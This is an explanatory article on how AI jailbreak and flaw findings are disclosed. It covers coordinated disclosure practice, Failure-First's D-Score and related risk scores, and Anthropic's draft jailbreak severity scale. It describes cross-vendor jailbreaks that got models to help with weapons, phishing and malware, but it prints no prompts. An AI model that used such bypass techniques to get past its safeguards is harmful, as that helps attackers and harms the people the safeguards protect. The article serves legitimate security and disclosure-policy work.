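# Tiered disclosure of AI vulnerabilities: coordinated disclosure, delayed publication and withholding

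## What counts as an AI vulnerability and how flaws are normally disclosed

Tiered disclosure is an approach to handling research on the weaknesses of AI models. Someone who discovers that the right prompting makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse can publish the finding immediately, report it to the developer and wait, publish a summary without the working details, or tell no one. Under a tiered framework, the finding is rated on a few criteria, and the rating determines which option to take.

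Software security has faced a version of this choice for decades, and the AI frameworks borrow heavily from its approach. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, mediates between people who find software bugs and the companies that have to fix them. According to its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, everyone involved keeps asking what they should do in response to what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when they have nothing more to do and nobody else to inform.

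### The terms

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model or its safeguards that someone can exploit to cause harm. The safeguards include the model's training to refuse certain requests and any filters the developer adds around it. A jailbreak is a way to get past these safeguards through prompting. Some jailbreaks work for only one kind of request. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, so someone who has it doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each one.

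"Flaw" is a broader term than "vulnerability". *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed it for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. A hiring model that marks down applicants from one ethnic group has a flaw, even though nobody is attacking it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not the policy is written down. It reserves "incident" for a real event that has already done harm or broken a policy. In practice the two definitions of a flaw cover much the same things, except that the 2024 version requires a written statement of what the model is for.

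The definition of "vulnerability" determines which disclosure process a report enters. CERT/CC counts any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy, and a jailbreak fits that definition fairly easily. The CVE programme, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, requires damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. That is harder to show when a chatbot writes a phishing email for a stranger, since it has leaked no data and is still running. OpenAI's (2025) policy on CVE identifiers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses and sends them to separate channels. NVIDIA similarly argues that CVEs should not usually be assigned to individual models, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around them. Microsoft (2023) did not consider the ability to inject part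 of a prompt to be a vulnerability in itself.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) quotes the CVE rules of the time, under which an issue must count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, even if other parties disagree. Under those rules, excluding jailbreaks is at least partly the vendors' decision.

### How software security handles a report

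Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developers about a flaw privately and giving them time to respond before it is made public. The practice is much older than its best-known manual, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) wrote for CERT/CC. Cattell and colleagues give the practice a thirty-year history.

Typically, the finder reports the bug to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor is hard to reach or many vendors are involved. The vendor confirms that the problem is real, ranks it against other reported problems, and then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. The finder and vendor publish an advisory describing the problem and the remedy, and the organisations that run the software install the fix. Until the advisory appears, the finding stays private for an agreed period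 called an embargo, because publicising a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers more than anyone else. Once a fix is available, defenders need to know about the flaw, since otherwise they have no reason to install the patch quickly.

Two systems help people identify vulnerabilities and rate their severity, though neither covers how much a finder should publish. A CVE identifier is a unique number for one vulnerability, usually in one product, so that finders, vendors and defenders know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, the American non-profit that leads the programme, lets more than a hundred other organisations assign the numbers. The first appeared in 1999, and Spring and colleagues counted about 140,000 entries by August 2020. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only vulnerabilities that have a CVE identifier, and when federal rules require agencies to patch all "known"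 vulnerabilities, agencies usually take "known" to mean "in that database". The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates the technical severity of a vulnerability as a number, which helps security teams decide what to patch first when they don't have time to patch everything.

The procedure sometimes works for language models almost unchanged. In 2023 a group led by Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT output text from its training data. According to Cattell and colleagues, the group told OpenAI privately, waited ninety days and then published. Disclosure was simpler than for many AI findings because the group had only one company to notify, and that company could check the leak itself.

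### Where models strain the procedure

Someone who finds a flaw has to know whom to tell, and a jailbreak may need to be reported to many companies. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost the same wording across companies, one on the services of eight and the other on the services of seven. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and it published on 25 April. Most of these companies therefore had fifty days' notice before publication, while X had seventeen. CERT/CC wrote that affected vendors had altered their services, but the only vendor statement in the record is from DeepSeek, which classed the matter as a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability.

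Millions of people share the same chat models, so a vulnerability in one model can affect all of its users. In *Securing AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) had instead predicted that machine learning vulnerabilities would often be specific to one user's system, because models adapt to the people who use them. That prediction is still reasonable for products like their example, a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face.

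Whoever finds an AI flaw has to notify everyone it affects. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that the forms had 7 to 53 fields and that recipients do not by default pass reports on to other affected parties. (They call a flaw "universal" if it affects many systems, whereas a universal jailbreak works across many requests.) In response, they built FLARE-AI, which sends one standard report to several recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the tool is linked to CERT/CC, whose staff can review a report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected vendor.

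Flaws in AI models are harder to validate than a classic software bug such as a buffer overflow, which is either in the code or not, because vendors and users expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. The vendor learns almost nothing from one missed email, and even thousands may lead only to a routine update of the training data.

Suppose a vendor states that its malware detector misses one malicious file in ten, and a reporter submits a hundred malicious files, of which the detector missed twelve. The expected number is ten, with a standard deviation of three from chance alone, so twelve misses are not good evidence of a flaw. Thirty misses would be more than six standard deviations above the expected number, and the vendor would need to explain them. But this reasoning depends on how the reporter picked the files. If the reporter ran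 a thousand files and submitted only the hundred that the detector missed, the detector was performing exactly at its stated rate.

Cattell and colleagues designed their 2024 proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, largely around this difficulty. The vendor writes an extended model card, a document that states what the system is for and which known problems the vendor does not intend to fix, with measurable targets where possible. A reporter submits sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The vendor checks whether the samples support the report, then decides whether they breach the card. It can reject the report on technical or statistical grounds, or as out of scope. The reporter can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor would not show to the reporter.

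A vendor that promises little may have few flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues recognized this problem, contrasting the extensive model card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for Mistral's base model. They proposed a "common use" clause that brings widespread uses into scope even if the vendor never listed them, but they left the threshold for "widespread" blank. They planned a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* confirms that hundreds of red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, took part in tests of these ideas there. FLARE-AI grew out of the same line of work.

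Jailbreaks only partly fit this statistical picture. A reporter chooses jailbreak prompts because they work, but an attacker would choose the same way, so the vendor has little reason to object that the sample is biased. In the spam example, Cattell and colleagues likewise grant that a report becomes valuable once it describes an easy way around the filter. The vendor then needs to know how often the method succeeds when someone repeats it.

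Security staff distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the weakness in place but reduces its impact. Vendors of AI models can often offer only mitigations. Lohn and Hoffman cite a competition to harden image classifiers against subtly altered pictures. The winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, it needed additional training on over a billion images, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. Protecting a model against one attack can also make it more vulnerable to another. For example, a classifier that resists attempts to hide a tank may become easier to trick into seeing tanks that aren't there. Vendors may also decide that a flaw isn't worth the cost of retraining. OpenAI made that decision about a bug affecting GPT-3, its main language model at the time, when retraining would have cost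 an estimated $4.6 million.

These figures date from 2022 or earlier and are mostly for image classifiers. Hosted chat models are easier to defend in one respect, because the developer can change the service for everyone at once, without users having to install a patch. But Cattell and colleagues point out that users generally cannot see which version they are talking to, and that after a change nobody outside the developer can reproduce the problem. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether the developer removed the weakness or only blocked the reported examples, and a later version may bring the weakness back.

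When a flaw can only be partly mitigated, the main problem for disclosure is deciding when the embargo should end. In software, the advisory follows the patch, but a partial mitigation provides no such endpoint, so the parties must either pick a date or keep waiting. Lohn and Hoffman wanted guidance to prioritize mitigations over patches, so that the lack of a patch would no longer be a reason for silence. They had in mind the British government's practice of not disclosing vulnerabilities in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the ground that fixing one flaw in it brings no security benefit. They warned that similar reasoning about machine learning could leave users of a great many systems unaware of the risk.

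Publishing an advisory on ordinary software warns the people at risk, who run the product and can patch it or switch it off. With a jailbreak, the user is the one exploiting the product, and the harm may fall on someone who has never used a chatbot, such as the recipient of a phishing email, who has no patch to install. CERT/CC's record of two jailbreak techniques lists weapons, controlled substances, phishing emails and malware among the topics the techniques got models to address.

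In one of the CSET recommendations, Lohn and Hoffman urged that disclosures inform users and security managers as well as vendors, because users increasingly carry the risk. This is good advice for a company that buys a malware detector, but it is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because some of the users informed will want to use the jailbreak. Publication still has some defensive value, since companies that build products on the model and researchers working on defences can act on the news, but fewer of the people at risk can do so.

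Jailbreaks are usually text, so researchers who print their prompts to let others check the results also distribute the attack. A software advisory, by contrast, can name the product, the affected versions and the type of bug, and still leave a reader with real work to do before an attack runs. Failure-First, an AI safety research project, rates the offensive value of tested prompts at the maximum and that of a bare statement that attacks exist near zero.

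Lohn and Hoffman took the opposite view in 2022 and asked for more working exploits in disclosures. They argued partly that attacks on machine learning were brittle: a pattern painted on a missile launcher to fool a recognition system could fail if a single camera frame caught it from the wrong angle. That was a fair reading of the evidence then, but it is hard to apply to wording that worked almost unchanged on one company's chatbot after another. Their other argument is more convincing today. A security team can often find vulnerable software by looking up version numbers, whereas a team with a customised model may need to run the attack, using the same text that attackers want, to learn whether the model is susceptible.

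### The four disclosure tiers

Tiered frameworks offer four courses of action. Researchers can publish in full, releasing both the finding and the method behind it. They can publish in part, disclosing the finding's existence and general nature but not the details needed to reproduce it. They can coordinate first, telling the affected developers privately and giving them time to respond before publishing anything. Or they can withhold the finding, with no date set for its release. Failure-First, for example, assigns one of these four using a numerical risk score called the D-Score.

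## Scoring the risk of publishing a finding

Failure-First proposed the Disclosure Risk Score (D-Score) in March 2026 as an aid for choosing between the four tiers. Researchers rate a finding from 0 to 3 on four dimensions, add up the ratings and look up the total in a table of actions. Nobody has validated the score. Failure-First has applied it to five of its own findings and has no data on whether high-scoring findings do more harm once published than low-scoring ones.

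Failure-First is also a very small project. Adrian Wedd is the only human on its team page. The other members listed are sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each with a standing role such as statistician or ethics lead. These sessions produce the reports, and Wedd reviews the findings and decides what to publish. The D-Score is still worth examining because its rubric is complete enough for outsiders to check, which they can rarely do when researchers rely on unwritten norms.

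### The rubric

Specificity is the amount of operational detail in the text. Reproducibility is how easily a non-expert could repeat the attack using what the text discloses. Target scope is the range of deployed systems that are vulnerable. Defence availability is scored in reverse, so a rating of 3 means no defence exists.

| Rating | Specificity | Reproducibility | Target scope | Defence availability |
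|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A structural pattern, with nothing on how to build the attack | Nobody can repeat it from the disclosure alone | No deployed systems, only research models or hypothetical set-ups | An effective, tested, deployable defence exists |
| 1 | The category of attack and its general mechanism | A domain expert can, with moderate effort | One model version, one configuration or lab systems | Partial mitigations exist |
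| 2 | Enough method for an expert to reproduce it | A software engineer or computer science student can, with public tools | A model family, a class of deployment or one industry | No tested defence, but researchers could plausibly build one |
| 3 | Complete prompts and parameters, ready to copy | Anyone with programming access to the model can | Most or all models in a category | No known defence, and the weakness is structural |

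The D-Score is the plain sum of the four ratings, from 0 to 12. Each of four bands carries an action.

| Total | Tier | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Full disclosure | Publish structural patterns, statistics and general methodology |
| 4–6 | Restricted disclosure (partial publication) | Publish methodology and category-level findings; share prompts and tuned parameters only with other evaluators, under a confidentiality agreement |
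| 7–9 | Coordinated disclosure | Tell vendors, standards bodies and regulators before publishing anything; after a set period, publish structural findings only |
| 10–12 | Withhold | Publish nothing in any form; keep an internal record and reassess if defences change |

Even the full-disclosure band doesn't mention prompts. Failure-First's standing policy rules out publishing working exploits or specific attack prompts, whatever the score.

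The equal weights are deliberate. Failure-First argues that unequal weights would need a theory of which dimension matters most, that this theory would differ between a robotics lab and a group studying chatbots, and that weights tend to hide their authors' preferences. A researcher who thinks one dimension matters more for a particular finding should write down why and change the threshold rather than the weights.

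### Scoring a cross-vendor jailbreak

One of the project's worked examples is a jailbreak pattern that exploits an ordinary, legitimate kind of request. It succeeded 30 to 42 percent of the time on frontier models. The description would let an expert reproduce the attack, so specificity is 2. Any machine learning engineer could carry it out without special equipment, so reproducibility is also 2. It affects nearly every model that follows instructions, whichever company built it, so target scope is 3. Defence availability is 2 because no vendor has deployed a defence and blocking all such requests would break legitimate uses, but researchers have a rough idea of how a defence would work.

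2 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 9

The total is at the top of the coordinated band. The researchers should share the mechanism with model developers, then publish only the structural finding.

Suppose the researchers cut the text to one structural statement, that a certain kind of legitimate request can weaken a model's safeguards. Specificity drops to 0, and so does reproducibility, since nobody can repeat the attack from that sentence alone. The total becomes 0 + 0 + 3 + 2 = 5, in the restricted band. If they instead leave the text as it was and somebody builds and tests a working defence, only defence availability changes. The total is then 2 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 7, which is still in the coordinated disclosure band. With both the shorter text and the defence, the total is 3 and the researchers can publish immediately.

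Redaction lowers the score more than a defence does, because two of the four dimensions describe the text and only one describes the defence. This is strange by the standards of software security, where a patch normally allows researchers to publish the details. At a score of 7, the researchers may publish only the structural statement, even after the vendors have had their time to respond. They could publish more only if the vendors installed the defence, which would also lower the score for target scope. If no deployed system remained vulnerable, the original text would score 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4, and the researchers could publish the method without the prompts. It is hard to see why the existence of a defence should lower the score less than deleting a few paragraphs does, though some caution is reasonable when nobody has installed the defence.

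The example is also circular. The structural statement scores 5, which allows researchers to publish methodology, but adding the methodology raises the score back to 9. The sensible reading is that a score covers only the draft being scored. That creates a loophole, because the restricted band carries no duty to notify vendors. Researchers who score only the short draft can publish it immediately, while those who score the whole finding must tell the vendors first. Scoring twice, which the D-Score does not include, would close the loophole. Researchers would score everything they know to decide whom to tell, then score the draft to decide what to publish.

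### Three levels of detail

Redaction works only if a finding can be split into parts that carry different risks. Failure-First had described three levels the day before it issued the D-Score. Structural findings, which are statistical patterns, categories of vulnerability and results about what defences cannot achieve, go to the public. Methodological details, such as how a benchmark works or how its graders classify answers, go to other evaluators and to companies that deploy the models, on agreed terms. Operational material, which consists of specific prompts with high success rates on identified models, goes only to the affected developers and the relevant regulators, and any wider release depends on progress on defences.

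Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly supported sharing higher-level insights broadly while reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted each recipient's access to depend on its security clearance or legal mandate.

A single jailbreak usually has material at all three levels, and the three-level scheme sends each part to a different audience. The D-Score instead gives the whole finding one total and one tier. Failure-First maps the lowest score band to structural disclosure, the next to methodological and the third to operational, but this mapping ignores differences in risk between parts of the same finding. The structural part of a finding that scores 9 is no more dangerous just because working prompts also exist in a private folder.

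Some findings can't be separated into a pattern to publish and operational detail to withhold. In another of the project's examples, ordinary plain-language instructions to a robot, each harmless by itself, can combine into a dangerous physical action. Failure-First conceded in an earlier report that nothing in this finding could be redacted, because the pattern is itself the operational detail. It said that in biosecurity, by contrast, reviewers can often assume that authors could remove one mutation or synthesis step from a paper and keep the scientific contribution.

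### SRDA and the urgency score

That earlier report introduced SRDA, four factors that researchers judge in words. Severity is the worst physical harm that could follow if an attacker reproduced the technique in the most dangerous plausible setting. Reproducibility is the expertise and resources the attacker would need. Defensibility is whether a defence is known, even if nobody has deployed it. Asymmetry is whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more. It favours disclosure when attackers already find the technique obvious but defenders haven't understood it, and counts against disclosure when no attacker has thought of the technique.

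Failure-First applied SRDA to thirteen families of attack on robot-control models. It placed three in the group of highest concern, for which researchers publish the pattern and hold back the specifics. It judged three more suitable for publication alongside defensive context, and the remaining seven suitable for ordinary academic publication. It kept SRDA qualitative because, it said, the inputs "do not support precise quantification". Four days later it released the D-Score, which it describes as a simplified, scoreable version of the same factors. The author set the D-Score's thresholds by judgement, guided by the five worked examples. The project argues that numbers are practical because a research team can apply four short scales in a meeting, compare findings and see exactly where two people disagree.

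Between the two came U(V), an urgency score for a vulnerability V. Where the D-Score concerns how much to publish, U(V) is meant to show how soon. Failure-First rates five variables from 0 to 5 and combines four of them:

U(V) = C × P × (1 − D/5) / (1 + O)

C is the physical harm that could result, and P is how close vulnerable systems are to being in use near people. D is how far defenders can act on the disclosure. A high D means that a defence exists, which is the reverse of the D-Score's convention. O is operational specificity. The fifth variable, novelty, does not appear in the formula. If the score is above 8, researchers should publish the structural finding immediately. Between 4 and 8, they should notify affected parties first. Between 1 and 4, they should publish through normal academic channels with redactions, and at 1 or below they should keep only an internal record.

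The project's collection of working attacks on robot-control models has C = 5, P = 3, D = 1 and O = 4. Its urgency is 5 × 3 × 0.8 / 5 = 2.4, which calls for academic publication with the prompts removed. The general observation that a robot's useful abilities are also what make it dangerous has C = 5, P = 4, D = 1 and O = 0, which gives an urgency of 16 and calls for immediate publication. Redacting the attack collection until O = 0 would raise its urgency from 2.4 to 12. The two scores are consistent here, since redaction makes a text both safer and more urgent to publish.

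Failure-First writes that a new defence should increase urgency because defenders can now act on the finding, but its formula does the opposite. If D for the attack collection rose from 1 to 4, U would fall from 2.4 to 0.6, and the researchers would have no obligation to tell anyone outside the project. The formula also gives any text-only finding a score of zero, because C is 0. That excludes most chatbot jailbreaks, including ones that help a person do physical harm.

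The formula also makes one of the project's own exceptions nearly impossible to apply. Researchers must never disclose working prompts or attack code unless U is above 8 and they have a specific justification. But a fully working attack has O = 5, which limits U to 25/6, or about 4.2. The exception can apply only if someone calculates the urgency of a redacted version and then publishes the unredacted one. Failure-First calls the formula illustrative and says it has not calibrated it against expert judgement. Of the project's two numerical tools, only the D-Score gives a usable answer for text jailbreaks.

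### What the sum implies

Four ratings with four levels each make 256 possible profiles. Of these, 35 fall in the full-disclosure band, 115 in the restricted band, 91 in the coordinated band and 15 in the withhold band. Real findings won't spread evenly over these profiles. For instance, specificity and reproducibility tend to rise together, so a ready-to-copy prompt that nobody can reproduce is very unlikely. Still, the counts show that the withhold band is hard to reach, since it requires at least 10 of the 12 points.

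A single zero therefore rules out withholding, since the other three dimensions can add up to only 9. For example, a jailbreak with complete prompts that anyone can run against nearly every model, but for which a tested defence exists, scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9, so the researchers coordinate disclosure with vendors. That seems right, since the vendors can install the defence but need to be told about it.

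Specificity and reproducibility, which depend on the draft, contribute up to 6 points to the total. Target scope and defence availability, which depend on circumstances outside it, contribute up to 6 more. If researchers can redact a draft down to a bare pattern, only the second pair adds to its score, so it never exceeds the restricted band. This contradicts the top band's rule that researchers may publish nothing "in any form", because most findings that score 10 or more could be written up in a form that scores 6 or less.

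The second half also sets a minimum score. A jailbreak that works across vendors and has no tested defence starts at 3 + 2 = 5, so editing cannot bring it into the full-disclosure band. If most jailbreaks are like this, target scope and defence availability add roughly the same number every time and do little to distinguish them. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found a similar problem when it applied older schemes to 56 attacks on language models. In DREAD, a scheme from software security, nearly all the damage ratings were 7, 8 or 9 out of 10, too close together to rank the attacks. Nobody has run that check on the D-Score, and five examples are too few to do so.

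### Findings published despite their score

Failure-First presents its five examples as consistent with its existing disclosure practice, but says this does not validate the score, because the score was designed to match that practice. Even so, three of the five examples match only loosely.

One example is the impossibility result that a robot system cannot have full capability, certifiable safety and operational transparency all at once. The finding contains no attack, so specificity and reproducibility are both 0. It applies to all such robots and by its nature has no remedy, so the other two ratings are each 3. The total of 6 means restricted disclosure, but the result contains nothing to restrict, and the project published it in full. The project explained that two zeros make the offensive risk negligible whatever the other ratings are. This is a good reason, but it amounts to ignoring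 the total and deciding on two dimensions alone.

Failure-First itself uses this case to illustrate a drawback of equal weights. A finding rated 2, 2, 1 and 1 also scores 6, even though it describes an attack that an engineer could carry out. The project suggests that doubling the weights of specificity and reproducibility might suit some fields, though this would make scores harder to compare between fields.

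The finding about ordinary instructions to robots scores 1 for specificity, because the published description stays at category level, and 3 for everything else. The total is 10, so under the table the project should have published nothing. It published the category-level finding but kept the specific scenarios private, and described this as correct because adding the scenarios would raise the total to 12. That justifies keeping the scenarios private, but not publishing a text that already scores 10. More redaction would not have helped much. Even with specificity at 0, the total would be 9, because anyone can reproduce an attack that consists of ordinary language.

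SRDA places the same finding in the group of highest concern, where the rule is to publish the pattern and withhold the specifics, as the project did. Failure-First also softens the top band in a shorter summary of the D-Score, which calls for withholding until defensive measures exist and omits the ban on every form of publication. SRDA, the qualitative tool, describes the project's behaviour better than the numerical D-Score does.

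The cross-vendor jailbreak is a milder case. It scores 2 for specificity because, as Failure-First explains, its published reports already describe the approach well enough for an expert to reproduce it. The total score is 9, so only a structural statement should have been published.

### Agreement between scorers

All four ratings involve judgement, and nobody has measured how often two people would give the same ones. The little evidence available comes from the project's own documents, which are sometimes inconsistent. The finding that keyword filters are unreliable at detecting successful jailbreaks scores 2 in the full report and 1 in the shorter Failure-First summary. In another example, defence availability is rated 2, although the rationale begins with a statement that a partial defence exists, which is the criterion for a 1. Neither inconsistency changes the tier.

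The bands are narrow, so small differences in scoring can change the tier. Of the 256 profiles, 165 are one point away from a different tier, as are four of the five worked examples (with totals of 6, 6, 9 and 10).

Suppose a finding's correct rating is 2 on every dimension, for a total of 8. A scorer gets each rating right half the time, and otherwise is equally likely to be one point too high or one too low. That scorer would choose the correct tier about 71 percent of the time and withhold the finding about 14 percent of the time. The scorer's error rates for individual ratings are invented, but they are not especially pessimistic for scales that depend on guesses about what an engineering student could do.

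Failure-First has both the researchers who made a finding and an independent ethics reviewer score it. The researchers know the details best, but researchers tend to underrate the risk of their own work. If the two sets of scores differ by more than 2 points on any dimension, the researchers and the reviewer discuss the disagreement, document it and use the higher score by default.

On a scale from 0 to 3, two scores differ by more than 2 only when one is 0 and the other is 3. A researcher could rate a finding 1 on every dimension and the reviewer could rate it 3, for totals of 4 and 12, without triggering a discussion. The researcher would be recommending partial publication and the reviewer complete silence. A threshold of one point would work better, or a rule that any difference in tier requires discussion.

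Taking the higher score also has a drawback, because it biases scores upward. If two of the hypothetical scorers above work independently and always keep the higher rating on each dimension, the finding that should score 8 ends up in the withhold band about 51 percent of the time. Some upward correction is welcome where researchers underrate their own findings, but nobody knows whether this correction is the right size.

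The rule also requires a reviewer, and it is unclear who that would be in a project with one human member. A second session of the same AI model would share many of the first one's blind spots. Failure-First acknowledges that its disclosure practices have had no independent ethical review, and its summary reports that it scored itself 9 out of 21 on its own scale of independence.

Its broader defence of the D-Score is that the total matters less than the discussion that scoring prompts. A team that writes down ratings of 2, 3, 2 and 1 has to ask whether a non-expert could reproduce the attack, and anyone who disagrees can point to the rating in question. This is an advantage over an unexplained decision, but it comes from the rubric and the written reasons, and a team could keep both without adding up the ratings.

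### Sums, products and gates

Adding ratings makes sense if each step up a scale multiplies the risk by about the same factor. If one more point means ten times as many potential attackers, or ten times as many vulnerable systems, then adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, just as adding exponents multiplies powers of ten. But a target scope of 0 means that no deployed systems are affected, so the attack poses no risk, while the sum counts it as a tenth of the risk at level 1. This is why the sum gives the wrong score for the impossibility result, which gives an attacker nothing to use.

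Multiplying the four ratings gives a score from 0 to 81, and a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. That is correct for the impossibility result but dangerously wrong for the ready-made attack, because vendors may not have installed the defence that exists against it. Of the 256 possible profiles, 175 score 0. The ranking also depends on where the scale begins. With ratings from 0 to 3, the ready-made attack (3, 3, 3, 0) scores 0, while a finding rated 1 on everything scores 1. If the same four levels ran from 1 to 4, the attack would score 64 and the other finding 16.

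With a gate, researchers answer questions in order, and some answers decide the outcome without the remaining questions. In a simple version, devised here only for comparison, they first ask whether a reader could carry out an attack from the text. If not, they publish. If so, they publish only when a defence is already in place on the affected systems, and otherwise coordinate. The table compares these methods and the suggestion to double the specificity and reproducibility scores, with the doubled version rescaled to keep the maximum at 12. Profiles list specificity, reproducibility, target scope and defence availability, in that order.

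| Finding | Profile | Sum | First two doubled | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable keyword filters | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 2 | 1.3 | 0 | Publish |
| Impossibility result | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 6 | 4.0 | 0 | Publish |
| Moderate attack, narrow scope | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 6.7 | 4 | Coordinate |
| Cross-vendor jailbreak | 2, 2, 3, 2 | 9 | 8.7 | 24 | Coordinate |
| Ordinary instructions to robots | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 10 | 9.3 | 27 | Coordinate |
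| Ready-made attack, defence not yet installed | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 9 | 10.0 | 0 | Coordinate |

Doubling the weights separates the two findings that tie at 6, but it leaves the impossibility result at 4, still in the restricted band. It also raises the ready-made attack to 10, a score at which researchers would tell nobody about a problem that vendors could fix. The gate avoids both errors, but its weakness is that the outcome depends on a few answers. Whether a one-sentence description of the robot finding lets a reader carry out an attack is debatable, and a different answer changes the outcome from coordinating to publishing. In a sum, the same disagreement would change the total by a point or two.

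Software security already uses gates. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes a method based on decision trees, in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. One possible tree ends in publishing or not publishing. CERT/CC avoids numbers as inputs and outputs. It notes that the designers of CVSS, the standard severity score for software, intended it to be accurate to within half a point. A score of 8.9 is therefore about 60 percent likely to be "high" and 40 percent likely to be "critical", which starts at 9.0. CERT/CC considers numbers more useful when data exist and the people involved agree on how to measure. The D-Score currently meets neither condition. Trees also take work, because their designers have to explain and justify every question and possible answer, though CERT/CC notes that they do this work infrequently.

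*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops shared AI tests, uses a simpler method. It treats every disclosure decision as irreversible because nobody can recall a published result, and it assesses all material by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not the typical case. Reassuring answers to other questions can't offset a bad worst case. The benchmark publishes an overall grade for each system, along with results by type of hazard and by category of attack pooled across systems. It withholds the specific attacks, the altered prompts and the code.

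The D-Score can't reflect that judgement because none of its four dimensions measures harm. SRDA begins with severity and U(V) with physical consequences, but Failure-First dropped both when it built the simpler score. It accepts that other dimensions may be relevant, such as how strongly a finding would motivate attackers, but says it left them out to keep the score usable. Omitting severity matters because a jailbreak that makes a chatbot insult people and one that makes it help with a weapon get the same total if they are equally easy to copy, widespread and hard to block.

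## Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The severity of a jailbreak is how much harm it lets people do, while the risk of publishing it is how much more harm they could do after reading about it. Suppose a prompt that makes a model help with many kinds of cyberattack has been circulating on public forums for a month. The jailbreak is severe, but a researcher who reprints the prompt adds little to the danger. Publishing an equally powerful prompt that only one researcher knows could do a lot of damage.

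The D-Score gives the wrong result for a prompt that is already circulating, because none of its four ratings covers whether attackers already have the method. A complete prompt that anyone can run rates 3 for specificity and 3 for reproducibility. If it works on a family of models and no tested defence exists, the total is 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, so the researcher must withhold the prompt even though it is already public.

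Developers need severity ratings for other purposes, mainly to choose which jailbreak to fix first and to tell governments how worried to be. Microsoft published a severity classification for AI systems in 2023. According to Kumari's *Explained*, Microsoft says to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. That works once an incident has happened, but the scales that appeared in 2026 are meant for rating a technique before anyone has used it to do harm.

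### Four ratings and a level

In July 2026, Anthropic released a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The company was then restoring access to its Claude Fable 5 model, which it had been forced to suspend by US export controls over a reported jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a shared standard would help developers triage new findings and describe the risk consistently to governments and industry. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are helping to write the scale.

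Assessors rate a jailbreak on four axes. One is capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit frameworks. The top rating of 4 is for a jailbreak that produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the rating, because attackers still need expertise to pick the few working results out of many bad ones.

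Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability rates 0. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, gets the maximum score.

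Anthropic considers hacking skill under capability gain and skill in prompting language models under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that only a very skilled prompter can use may still produce attacks that would take a professional hacker weeks, so it can rate high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The four ratings add up to a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If "several" means four, a critical jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a low one. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

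Two rules modify the sum. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops before the sum is calculated and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the technique is. This prevents the kind of error that the D-Score produces with the impossibility result.

The other rule lets assessors use their judgement to raise the final level, but never to lower it. Anthropic suggests three possible reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous enough to need a response on its own, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software. It may exploit a basic capability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Or it may combine with other open findings into something materially worse.

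The one-way rule makes sense as protection against developers who underrate jailbreaks of their own models, but it also means assessors cannot correct a sum that is too high. Suppose a prompt is public, easy to use and effective on many tasks, but its output is only slightly better than what existing tools provide. It gets a low rating for capability gain and top ratings for everything else, and assessors cannot lower the resulting level.

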